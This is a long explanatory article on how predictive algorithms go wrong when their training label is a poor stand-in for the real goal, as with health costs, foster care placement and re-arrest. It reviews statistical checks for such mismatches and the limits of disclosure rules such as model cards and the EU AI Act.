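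De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could hear the call and look up the family's records, so a wrong zero in the model's inputs did not hide the true history from them. The workers had also made these decisions for years without a score. New staff who have always had one might do worse. The tool did not explain its scores, and the researchers aren't sure whether explanations would have helped. With an explanation, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the explanation and stopped looking at the records.

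The scores were wrong because of errors in the input data, though, and the model still predicted the same label. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with what the model would have predicted from correct data. Their results show that workers can notice when a family's history is missing, which is easier than noticing that foster care is a poor measure of danger.

Grimon and Mills (2025) came closer to testing that in a later trial, *Better Together?*. They randomly varied whether teams of child protection workers in another US county could consult a similar score, in a sample of 4,681. The model was trained to predict removal into foster care within two years. Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which were not used to build the model. Where teams had access to the score, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although the overall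 rate of investigation did not change.

The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions, but access to it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores, so they did not get this result by following it. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them focus more on the new allegation and what had changed at home. They may have been asking which children a visit would help, which the model did not predict. Simulations suggested that following the score automatically would have worked less well, but the law did not allow the researchers to test this directly.

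### When people over-trust, under-trust or correct

The workers in both counties had their own information about the child's safety, knew roughly where the score came from, and were free to disagree with it. In Grimon and Mills's trial, they also discussed each case in a group. The doctors who reviewed the cost algorithm's choices also knew their patients but corrected little, so such knowledge is evidently not enough. Administrative rules may have limited them, and the label "health risk" did not indicate that they should look for poor access to care.

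According to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize, people are more likely to follow a score blindly when the task is complicated and time is short. Much of that research concerns pilots and control-room operators, who stop looking for problems that the system has not flagged. People are more careful when they expect to answer publicly for a decision. Too little trust is more common when models forecast human behaviour, where even the best model makes obvious mistakes. People lose faith in a model after seeing such mistakes, especially repeated ones, and regain some if they can adjust its output.

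A wrong label interferes with this kind of learning because people rarely recognize the mistakes it causes. The journal editor who rejected the dosing paper will see that it collects few citations and will probably trust the score more. An editor who had overruled the score and published the paper would see the same low count and might conclude that the model had been right. To learn otherwise, either editor would have to find out what hospitals had done with the dose.

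## Can builders detect the mismatch before release?

The developer of the editor's score could have looked for the mismatch before the editor rejected any papers. Some checks need only an afternoon's discussion, while others need new data or assumptions that no data can confirm. Starting with the discussions makes sense because they show what the other checks should look for.

### Writing down the goal and the rival labels

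The builder starts by writing one sentence that says what the decision-maker wants to know and another that says what the label records. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, recalls an admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School that learned, from past decisions, to screen out women and racial minorities. The goal was presumably "this applicant will do well here", while the label meant "past selectors would have let this applicant in". A builder who compared the two sentences would easily see that the label counted the selectors' prejudices as evidence of merit.

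The builder then lists other possible labels, such as exam results after the first year, and asks who might get the wrong value under each one. For example, exam results exist only for people the school admitted, and health costs understate the needs of sick people who can't get to a doctor. The builder uses the answers to decide which groups to look at in later checks.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proposes building this step into the model by basing predictions on expert-written criteria chosen to match the goal. Such criteria can omit only what the experts fail to think of, but these omissions are also the weakness of the whole exercise. For example, a team that has never spoken to a nurse may not know that one ward bills sepsis differently from another.

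### Comparing whom each label selects

When several labels are available, the builder can train the same kind of model on each and compare the people each model selects. In the hospital study, this comparison showed that changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

The editor's developer might train one model on citations and another on mentions in treatment guidelines, then use each to select 1,000 manuscripts. If 600 appear on both lists, whether the other 400 on each list are selected depends on which label the developer uses. The developer can read some of those manuscripts, and the dosing paper would probably be among them.

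A disagreement like this shows that at least one label departs from the goal, but not which one. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out what a builder has to assume to conclude more. Suppose Black patients have more diagnosed conditions than white patients with the same score. The score may understate how ill the Black patients are, or doctors may diagnose them more readily. If race affects diagnoses only through illness, the second explanation is ruled out, and equally ill Black and white patients must be getting different scores.

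Even under that assumption, equal numbers of diagnoses at the same score don't prove equal illness, because diagnoses may be too rough a record to show a difference. The assumption also has to come from someone who knows how doctors make diagnoses. Comparing labels fails, too, when they all share a fault. For example, costs, appointments and prescriptions all miss the illness of a patient who never reaches a clinic.

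### Measuring the goal for a small sample

A better measure of the goal, even for a few people, can show which label is wrong. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses a US health survey that asks people whether they have ever been diagnosed with diabetes and also measures their blood sugar. The blood test identifies people with undiagnosed diabetes. Earlier research estimated that 29% of uninsured people with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured people with diabetes. Because of this gap, a model trained on diagnoses would treat lacking insurance as a sign of better health.

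A builder would need about 160 people with diabetes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If one adult in ten has diabetes, finding them would take about 1,600 blood tests per group, which an insurer with millions of members can afford more easily than a county clinic can. A builder who tested only 200 people from each group would probably miss the difference and might wrongly conclude that the label was sound.

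The sample also has to include people with low scores, because a bad label causes the system to overlook them. Some will decline the test, and those who do may be the same people who avoid doctors.

### Using agreement among experts

No medical test shows whether a child is in danger, so experienced staff may offer the best available second opinion. One worker usually handles each report to a child protection hotline, so the records don't directly show whether several workers would have agreed. To estimate agreement, De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model to predict the workers' decisions. They then use *influence functions*, which estimate how much a prediction would change if particular training cases counted for less.

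A model may predict with high confidence that workers would investigate a certain report. If that prediction depends on decisions by many different workers, they probably agree about such cases, but if it depends on one or two people, it may only reflect their habits. A builder can then look for reports that the workers would consistently investigate but that a model trained on foster care placements rates as low-risk.

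Such reports point to either something the label leaves out or a prejudice the workers share. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the apparent consensus flags different groups of families, but they say this can't settle which it is. Families in one group might really need more help, so someone has to read the reports to find out.

Influence functions can also help to find wrong labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) tests this on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, but the researchers created the errors by switching correct labels to incorrect ones. A switched label may stand out because similar images carry the right one. The mismatch would be much harder to catch this way when health costs stand in for health needs, since each bill correctly records what was spent.

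### Testing what a score should not predict

Coston proposes a statistical test for discriminant validity. The builder chooses one or more *permissible* outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the goal, and an *impermissible* outcome, which the score is not supposed to measure. A law school might choose grades as the permissible outcome and race as the impermissible one. A developer of a depression test might choose depression as the permissible outcome and chronic pain as the impermissible one, because patients with the two conditions may need different treatment.

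A score can predict an impermissible outcome to some extent without being faulty, since race and grades may be related for historical reasons. Coston therefore asks whether the score predicts the permissible outcomes *better* than the impermissible one. The test has three steps:

1. **Recalibration.** On data set aside for the purpose, the builder converts the score s into a probability of each outcome with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(As + B)). A and B are fitted separately for each outcome, so the same score might become a 60% chance of good grades and a 95% chance of being white.
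2. **Losses.** On fresh data, the builder calculates how far each probability was from what happened. Coston mainly uses *log loss*, which is −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the actual result. A 90% forecast costs 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, and a 50% forecast always costs 0.69.
3. **Comparison.** With one permissible outcome, the builder subtracts its loss from the impermissible loss for each person and tests whether the differences tend to be positive. With several, the builder ranks the losses within each person, averages the rank of the impermissible outcome, and checks whether that average is higher than random shuffling would produce.

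The null hypothesis is that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one. With a single permissible outcome, this is

E[impermissible loss] ≤ E[permissible loss]

If the data reject this hypothesis, the builder has evidence that the score passes. Coston sets the test up this way so that a bad score rarely passes by luck. A failure is inconclusive because either a bad score or too little data can cause it, just as a small drug trial may miss a real benefit. Coston advises collecting more data first. If the score still fails, the builder should reconsider the label, and perhaps whether to predict at all, rather than adjust the model until it passes.

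A builder who runs several tests also needs a stricter standard, because one of them might succeed by chance. Coston uses Holm's correction. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one exceeds its limit.

### Law students and COMPAS

To try out the test, Coston trained a model to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The features were their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. Coston also trained a second version against an adversary, a network that tries to guess race from the model's internal representation of each student, so that the model learns to hide it. The AUCs were:

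| Outcome | Ordinary model | Model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Final grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The ordinary model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of four outcomes for 45.7% of applicants and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of applicants and the worst for 5%, with a p-value near 1. The model trained to hide race did not pass for race either.

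Coston then applied the test to COMPAS, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The impermissible outcomes were being under 25, to check whether the score measures any risk beyond being young, and being Black. The AUCs were close, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. COMPAS did not pass for age, with a p-value near 1. It also did not pass for race, where the p-value of 0.0255 was just above Holm's limit of 0.025 for the smaller of two p-values. But an appendix to the paper reports a p-value near zero for race and counts it as a pass, so the race result is too unsettled to rely on.

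### How a useless score would do

These results look alarming, but it helps to ask what the test would make of a score that consisted of random numbers. Recalibration would turn it into the same forecast for everyone, namely the share of people who have the outcome. If that share is p, the average log loss is

−p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

About 93% of the law students were white, so the random score's loss on race would be about 0.25. Its loss on grades would be 0.69, because grades split evenly at the median. By this measure, the random score would appear to predict race much better than it predicts grades, even though it contains no information about either.

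The ranking has the same problem. The random score would give every student a 93% chance of being white, a loss of 0.07 for each white student. The paper's figures imply that fewer than 93% of students passed the bar, so race would be the best-predicted outcome for every white student, or 93% of the total, and the worst for the other 7%. The real score's figures are almost the same, at 91% and 5%, so they are very little evidence of what it learned. A forecast of grades could match the random score's loss on race by giving every student either a 93% or a 7% chance of good grades and being right 93% of the time, but no admissions office has a model that accurate.

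Coston reports that the average loss was 0.50 higher for first-year grades than for race. About 0.44 of this difference comes from the different shares of people. The remaining 0.06 comes from the score itself, which improved on a random score by more for race than for grades.

The AUCs, 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, are better evidence because they don't depend on how common an outcome is. The reported percentages imply a test set of about 4,700 students, far too many for chance to explain a gap this large. The concern about race is therefore justified, although the formal test adds little support for it.

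The AUCs could understate how well the model predicts grades. Students with high admission scores tend to go to schools where their classmates also have high scores, which could make their grades look ordinary. Coston acknowledges that grades depend on the school and that the dataset is missing some records, particularly those of non-white applicants.

The AUC for race fell to 0.64 for the model trained to hide race, close to the AUCs for the other outcomes. That is a large improvement, but the p-value remained near 1.

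The age result for COMPAS is weaker still. The paper doesn't report how many defendants were under 25, but judging by its other figures, the share was about 22%. A random score would then have a loss of 0.53 on age and 0.69 on re-arrest, a gap of 0.16. The measured gap was 0.14, so COMPAS improved on a random score slightly more for re-arrest than for age. A score that ranks people by youth almost as well as by re-arrest may still deserve suspicion, but even a sound score would partly reflect age, because young people are re-arrested more often.

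One result in Coston's paper suggests that differences in how common the outcomes are can distort the comparison, even after the recalibration that Coston says prevents this. When Coston treated having a family income in the top category as impermissible, the model predicted it with an AUC of only 0.54, against 0.65 for final grades. The model still had a lower loss on income than on grades for 92% of students, which is roughly the share whose family income was not in the top category, and it did not pass the test. Coston also checked the method by treating final grades as impermissible and first-year grades as permissible. The test correctly failed to separate them, but this check couldn't expose the problem because both outcomes split roughly in half.

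The flaw can also let a bad score pass the test, which is more dangerous. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients die and half of its patients are women. A score that contains no information about death would have a loss of 0.10 on death. If the same score identified a patient's sex correctly nine times in ten, its loss on sex would be about 0.33. Because its loss on death is lower, it would pass as a predictor of death, although it measures only sex.

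A builder could avoid this by comparing how much better the score predicts each outcome than a random score would, or by putting margins of error around the AUCs. The version with several permissible outcomes needs another change because it uses an average rank, so a score could predict race better than one of three permissible outcomes and still pass if it predicted the other two well.

Any version of the test also depends on which outcomes are allowed. Coston points out that a score could pass because it predicts re-arrest well, even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime.

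### How much hidden crime would overturn a finding

A court cannot find out who actually reoffended, even for a small sample of people, so the size of the error in arrest records stays unknown. Builders can still use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how large the error would have to be to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this method to the error caused by people who reoffend without being caught.

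Take 100 released defendants, of whom 60 are not re-arrested. The score had flagged 15 of those 60 as high-risk, so its false positive rate appears to be 25%. Now suppose 6 of the 60 did reoffend. If the score had flagged all six, only 9 of the 54 true non-offenders were flagged, or 17%. If it had flagged none of them, the rate is 15 out of 54, or 28%. In general, with N people not re-arrested, F of them flagged, and h hidden reoffenders, the true rate lies between

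(F − h) / (N − h) and F / (N − h)

as long as h is no larger than F or N − F.

The researchers used this approach to re-examine the claim that COMPAS is equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that the only hidden reoffenders were white. A standard test on the recorded arrests found no significant racial difference in calibration. Twenty hidden reoffenders would have reversed that result if they all had a score of 8. If no more than 10% of reoffenders at any score could be hidden, reversing it would have taken 30.

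The arrest data can't rule out this worst case, though a significant difference can still be small. The AUC for white defendants was also uncertain. It was 0.69 on the recorded arrests, but it could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 if 5% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and from 0.51 to 0.84 if 12% were.

Hidden error can also make a fair score look unfair. A second tool, which the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data, appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. That finding could disappear if 6.9% of the white people who reoffended had escaped arrest.

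Whether such figures are plausible depends on the crime. For drug offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. Many researchers have regarded arrests for violent crime as a fairer measure, because police have less discretion over them.

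*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) compares arrest rates by offender race in police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62% versus 44%) and robbery (36% versus 19%), and small for murder and rape.

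Much of the difference came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by white offenders. A model trained on arrests across the state could wrongly rate people in Memphis as less dangerous because their assaults are less likely to lead to an arrest.

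These records omit unreported crimes, and some police forces may leave out cases without an arrest. They still show that a builder can't assume the error always runs in one direction. A builder can reasonably assume extra hidden offending among white defendants for drug crime, but not for robbery. The error also varies by type of crime, apart from race. Police made arrests in roughly a quarter of the rapes and most of the murders, so a score based on re-arrest may badly understate the risk from sex offenders.

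In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) applied sensitivity analysis to 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. They judged that 69% of these datasets had proxy labels. In one dataset, wrong labels for 5% of people and missing data for another 5% could push a measure of unfairness to its highest possible value. The most robust measure compared only how often a model selects people from each group. It is robust because it ignores the label, but for the same reason it can't show whether the model selected the right people.

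Fawkes and colleagues warn that sensitivity analysis can itself create a false sense of security. Strong assumptions narrow the range of answers, so the result looks precise even if the assumptions are wrong. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others later, so that the builder can see which ones produce the conclusion.

### Modelling how the label goes wrong

A builder who knows roughly how a label goes wrong can go beyond testing a range of errors and correct for them. Mikhaeil and colleagues do this for diabetes. Let u be the severity of a person's condition, which nobody observes directly. Their model says that

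the person has diabetes if u ≥ 0

the person has a diagnosis if u ≥ t + e

where t is how much worse the condition has to get before a doctor notices it, and e allows for personal habits such as putting off appointments. The threshold t is higher for people without insurance.

Diagnosis records can't reveal t, because they don't show who has diabetes without knowing it. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore based it on the earlier estimates that 29% of cases go undiagnosed among uninsured people and 16% among insured people. Roughly, if a model predicts a 7% chance of a diagnosis, the chance of diabetes is about 7/0.84, or 8%, for an insured person and 7/0.71, or 10%, for an uninsured one. If half of cases among the uninsured went undiagnosed, the uninsured person's chance would be 14%, but the diagnosis records would look the same.

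The researchers then compared the predictions with the blood tests. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, and including insurance as a feature made the underestimation worse for the uninsured. The corrected model came close to one trained on the blood tests.

Builders of crime models have no such check. In a simulation, the correction worked well when the researchers gave the model the right relationship between policing and crime. When they gave it the wrong one, its errors varied with how heavily police patrolled a neighbourhood. Mikhaeil and colleagues accept that nobody can measure that relationship in reality, so any prediction of crime from arrests depends on what its builder already believes about crime.

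Using several proxies together can reduce the need for outside figures. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) argue that replacing costs with chronic conditions only swaps one flawed label for another. Using the artificial copy of the hospital data, they modeled health as a hidden cause of costs, chronic conditions and other measures, and predicted health instead. This largely removed the racial gap in illness among patients with the same score. But like latent class analysis, the method needs measures whose errors are unrelated. If some patients have low costs and few diagnoses because they can't reach a clinic, both measures err in the same direction, and the model will overestimate those patients' health.

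The builder also has to decide whether to use one measurement rule for everyone. Kraus and Kern, in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, compare a common rule with separate rules for each racial group. Separate rules put each group on its own scale, which removes even real differences in average illness between groups. The common rule gave smaller errors in their simulations. They advise builders not to choose by statistical fit alone, because the right choice depends on the context.

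### Which mismatches the data can reveal

Builders can detect a mismatch when they have two records of the same goal whose errors have different causes. Blood pressure readings helped expose the fault in the cost label, and blood sugar readings reveal undiagnosed diabetes. Police reports that didn't lead to an arrest show that arrests mean different things in Memphis and Nashville. In each case the second record already existed, and a builder could have used it before release.

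More data won't help when every record depends on the same event, such as a visit to a hospital or a call to the police. The builder then needs someone who knows how people get into the records and who is left out. That might be a nurse, a social worker, or someone the system will score. They can help the builder set a plausible range for the error, so that a sensitivity analysis gives a useful estimate instead of a list of possibilities.

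When people disagree about the goal, a journal can compare labels to see how many papers would be labeled differently under another definition of importance, but the comparison can't establish which definition to use.

People who know the field help most when they review individual cases, especially those with conflicting labels and those with the lowest scores. A hospital pharmacist who read the manuscripts at the bottom of the editor's list might well have noticed the dosing paper.

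## Is disclosing the mismatch enough?

A developer who finds a mismatch but no better label can still offer the score and tell buyers what is wrong with it. In the editor's case, the developer could easily have done this, because the output already had an accurate name in the files. But the editor had only the heading "importance score" and an AUC.

### What the editor needed to know

A bare accuracy figure, such as "AUC 0.85 on 12,000 test papers", leaves out even the fact that the score predicts citations. A fuller disclosure would cover seven points. In this specimen the panel of researchers and its results are imaginary, like the rest of the example:

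| Point | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | The journal wants papers that will make other people's research or practice go better. |
| Label | The score is the estimated chance that a paper will be in the most-cited tenth of its year after five years. |
| Why we used this label | Every paper has a citation count, and important papers tend to collect citations. No database records importance. |
| Papers it is likely to misjudge | Scores are probably too low for papers by little-known authors, papers that report no effect, and work that changes practice without starting new research. They are probably too high for surveys of crowded fields. |
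| Evidence that the score tracks the goal | A panel rated 300 old papers without seeing their citation counts. The score's correlation with the ratings was 0.35, with a margin of error from 0.25 to 0.45. Of the 30 papers the panel rated highest, 18 scored below the journal's threshold. |
| Uses the evidence does not support | Rejecting a manuscript that nobody has read. Judging a person for a job, grant or promotion. |
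| When we will withdraw it | Each year, referees will read 200 random manuscripts from below the threshold. If 20 or more are as important as the panel's top tenth, we will withdraw the score, because choosing at random would do about as well. |

These figures help the editor decide how to use the score, which the AUC alone would not do. Suppose a tenth of the journal's 5,000 manuscripts are as important as the panel's top 30, and the score ranks them as it ranked those 30. Sending the 1,000 highest-scoring manuscripts to referees would include about 200 of the 500 important ones, twice as many as choosing at random, but the journal would reject the other 300. An editor might reasonably use such a score to decide which manuscripts to read first, but not to reject any unread.

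The entry on evidence takes the most work to fill in, because it requires data from outside the model. Coston and colleagues describe an attempt to provide such evidence by researchers who studied the Allegheny child welfare tool. The tool predicts removal from home, and the researchers found that children with higher scores also had a higher risk of going to hospital with an injury. They argued that removal was therefore a reasonable proxy for harm. This is the right sort of evidence, because an injury doesn't depend on the agency's decision to remove a child. But it is little help in judging whether the score tracks neglect that causes no injury, and a good disclosure would mention that.

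### What existing documents ask about the label

The usual form of disclosure is a *model card*, a short document that describes a model's purpose, training data and performance. Coston and colleagues note that these documents mostly present the developer's perspective. Since January 2025, US rules have required a detailed version for predictive tools in certified health record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes that version's 31 entries, which include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known limits, training data and performance.

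A developer could complete entries like these without justifying the choice of label. For an algorithm that predicts health costs, the entries might list the intended use as "finding patients who need extra care", the data as "insurance claims", and the performance as a high AUC. All three would be accurate, but readers would have to notice for themselves that the AUC measures how well the algorithm predicts costs, not how well it finds patients who need care.

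Wang and colleagues based their 27 questions on their seven criticisms of predictive optimization, only one of which concerns the label. The others cover issues a card can easily omit, such as whether a good prediction leads to a good decision and whether people can appeal. The questions also have a different audience. According to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, civil rights activists can use them to challenge a system, and developers can use them to check their own. An activist has more reason than a developer to press for an awkward answer, but usually can't compel a company to give one.

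Coston and colleagues propose a set of questions for a team to discuss before it builds anything. The team first asks whether the data contain a measure of the goal, and then whether a model would be consistent with people's values and keep working as conditions change. This order saves effort because a fairness audit is of little use if the model predicts the wrong thing.

The *Validity Case*, which Mukundan and colleagues propose, asks the most about labels. An institution has to defend every claim on which it bases a serious decision, including claims that appear only on a screen or in staff practice. The heading "importance score" would count as one. The institution must explain how it produced the labels, whose outcomes are missing, and what else could account for the pattern. It must also say who will answer a challenge and who can suspend the system. An assessor then examines the evidence,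 and each possible finding has a consequence:

| The assessor's finding | What the institution must do |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measure | Reformulate or withdraw it before relying on it |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is too weak | Get better evidence, narrow the use, or hold off |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Keep to that use, with enforceable limits and monitoring |
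| The evidence contradicts the claim, or a key assumption fails | Suspend the affected use, find out how far the problem extends, and reconsider past decisions |

In the hiring example, the assessor would require the employer to stop saying that a low score means poor diligence, in its guidance to managers and in the reasons it gives applicants. The employer would also have to postpone automatic rejections, because the model's evidence comes from people it hired and may not apply to all applicants. The forecast also needs a clearer label, because "left within a year" could include people who resigned, people the employer dismissed, and people whose records end.

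Nobody has yet tested whether a Validity Case improves decisions. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that producing more documents would not count as success. They also want independent assessment when the consequences are severe or the institution has a reason to overlook problems, because an assessor who depends on the institution for work might approve weak evidence.

### A warning from researchers who predict impact

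Some researchers who build scores for scientific papers warn against misusing them. For *SCIIMPACT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 215,928 pairs of papers, datasets, models and code projects from 19 fields. One item in each pair had done better on one of seven measures: citations, awards, mentions in patents, media attention, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, dataset downloads or model downloads. A language model reads a short description of each item, such as a paper's title and abstract, and picks the more successful one. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, a small one the researchers trained for the task, was right 70% of the time for citations and 84% for awards.

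After their conclusion, Zhu and colleagues warn that if funders or employers relied on such predictions, researchers might tailor their writing to the model instead of doing better work. They ask users not to read predictions as "normative judgments of scientific merit". They also say awards and media attention may favour certain fields or institutions. They describe the models as "decision-support and filtering tools" for people exploring the literature.

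This is much better than an accuracy figure alone, because it identifies a likely misuse and explains the harm. But filtering is what the journal editor did. An editor who read the warning could conclude that using a threshold to choose which manuscripts go to referees was acceptable, as long as a person made the final decision. The paper's introduction makes that reading easier by listing "scientific evaluation" among the purposes of impact prediction.

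The warning also leaves out several entries in the specimen. Zhu and colleagues don't measure how closely any of the seven signals follows experts' views of merit, or how much the models favour particular institutions. They also don't say what finding would make them withdraw a model. Their citation test includes only papers with at least ten citations, so it can't show how the models treat work that almost nobody cited. These are small faults in a research benchmark, but a company that turned one of the models into a product for journals or funders would have to supply the missing entries itself.

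### Which rules apply in December 2026

Article 10(2)(d) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to making developers justify a label. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, it covers the assumptions developers make about what their data measure and represent. As Mukundan and colleagues summarize the Act, Articles 13 to 15 cover human oversight, accuracy, robustness and information for the organizations that use a system. The duty to inform these organizations is in a separate article from the duty to examine the label, so they may not learn everything the developer had to consider.

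None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment adopted this year postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Annex III includes hiring and promotion, so the duties would probably apply to a university that promoted staff by their "importance scores" but not to a journal that ranked manuscripts.

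One reason for the delay is that the detailed technical standards are late. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Act's demands on high-risk systems as excessive and complains that the amendment mostly postponed them without fixing them.

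In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a section, MEASURE 2.5, on showing that a system is valid and reliable before anyone uses it. According to Mukundan and colleagues, the accompanying playbook distinguishes construct validity from other kinds of validity and discusses proxies for qualities such as honesty and "hireability". It advises developers to document their assumptions and consult people who know the field. This is close to what Jacobs and Wallach ask for, but the guidance is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without penalty.

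The US card for health software remains compulsory until 28 December. The US health department introduced the requirement as the first of its kind (HHS, 2023). In October 2026 the department's health technology office, ONC, issued a rule that abolishes it, along with a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents this as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on software developers. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of these tools also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, which leaves a rule against discrimination as their only federal safeguard.

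### Do people read these documents and act on them?

ONC justified the repeal partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients. In its proposal, quoted by Healthcare Dive, it also said it had "no publicly available evidence" that the requirement had improved care, for instance by leading hospitals to remove poor algorithms or test them on local patients. But the requirement took effect in 2025, the same year ONC published the proposal, so hospitals had had less than a year to read the cards, test the tools and report what they found. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show that the cards failed.

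Most people who commented on the proposal opposed the repeal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some replied that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. This seems right especially for a mismatched label, because a purchasing committee can refuse to buy a model, while a doctor using it can't change what it predicts. If a committee had read that Epic's first sepsis model dated the illness from the moment a clinician acted, it could have asked how well the model worked before that moment. Still, neither ONC nor its critics have shown how often a card changed a hospital's decision.

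Incomplete documents are also a problem. The British benefits department's record left out details of the training data, and the back pain paper still promised optimal treatments in its abstract.

Wang and colleagues describe two cases in which outside scrutiny led to a tool's withdrawal. Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis model after independent researchers tested it and journalists reported the results. Oregon dropped its child welfare tool after news reports about racial bias in Allegheny County's. Two cases can't show how withdrawals usually happen, but they suggest that a disclosure is more useful if it contains enough detail for someone else to test the claim.

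Records of a system in use can contain information that a document written before release could not. Medicare is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians thus approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These were not necessarily all errors, because the system may have been right to pass some of them to a person. But a buyer would want to know the figure, especially as the vendors' pay depends partly on savings from denials. Records from the pilot became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

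### A chance to object, or an excuse for the seller

The best argument for disclosure is that people can't challenge a claim they don't know about. If an applicant learns that a score predicts leaving within a year, and not just that theirs was "low", they can explain that their three short jobs were all fixed-term contracts. But disclosure is of little use if nobody has to consider the explanation. Wang and colleagues describe a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data. The parents had no effective way to contest the decisions, and some ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros.

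A legal requirement also protects honest sellers. If one company tells a journal that its score has a correlation of 0.35 with importance, while a rival advertises "85% accuracy" without saying at what, the first company may lose the sale even if its product is better. Honest companies would be less likely to lose sales this way if every seller had to report the same things.

Disclosure can also shift the blame without reducing the harm. A company could put "not a measure of merit" on page 40 of a manual and go on selling an "importance score" to journals. When an editor rejects the dosing paper, the company can point to page 40, though the editor may have seen only the score's name. Optum's statement that its algorithm was no substitute for a doctor's expertise had a similar weakness, since doctors at the hospital in the 2019 study corrected little of the disparity. Researchers have not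 yet tested whether people decide differently once they know that a score predicts something else.

Disclosure can make a product look responsible when nobody should be selling it. Suppose a company discloses that its software judges honesty from facial expressions, and that it has no evidence the two are related. The company has been candid, but it has still given employers a tool for rejecting people without a reason.

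### How responsibility divides

In October 2026, groups representing US hospitals and doctors were lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for medical devices that use generative AI. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is even stronger for labels, because the builder chose the label and may be the only party that has seen the training data. But the builder can't know everything about how a particular hospital will use a score. Mukundan and colleagues therefore want builders to supply evidence about what a system can do, and want the institutions using it to show that the evidence applies locally and justifies their decisions.

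A sensible rule is that disclosure shifts responsibility only to people who can act on what they learn. Builders can change the label, test it against the goal and choose an honest name for the score, so they remain responsible for those things however much they disclose. They also remain responsible after the sale if they learn that customers are misusing the score.

Buyers decide whether to use the score and which decisions it will affect. They can also demand information that the law no longer requires. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 entries into their purchase contracts, ask for them again with every update, and record how often staff override a tool. A large hospital system may have the bargaining power to get these contract terms, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers, which is a reason to keep a legal minimum for disclosure.

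People who use a score day to day should attend to the case in front of them. A nurse who knows that a patient can't get to appointments should say so, and should report a score that looks wrong. It would be unfair to blame the nurse for a label that wasn't shown on the screen, or for following a score when managers penalize staff who don't.

The journal editor was both buyer and user. If the editor saw only the heading and the AUC, the editor could fairly blame the developer for most of what went wrong, but should still have asked what the score predicted. If the editor had read the specimen and still rejected manuscripts without reading them, the editor would be mainly responsible.

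### Renaming, restricting and withdrawing a score

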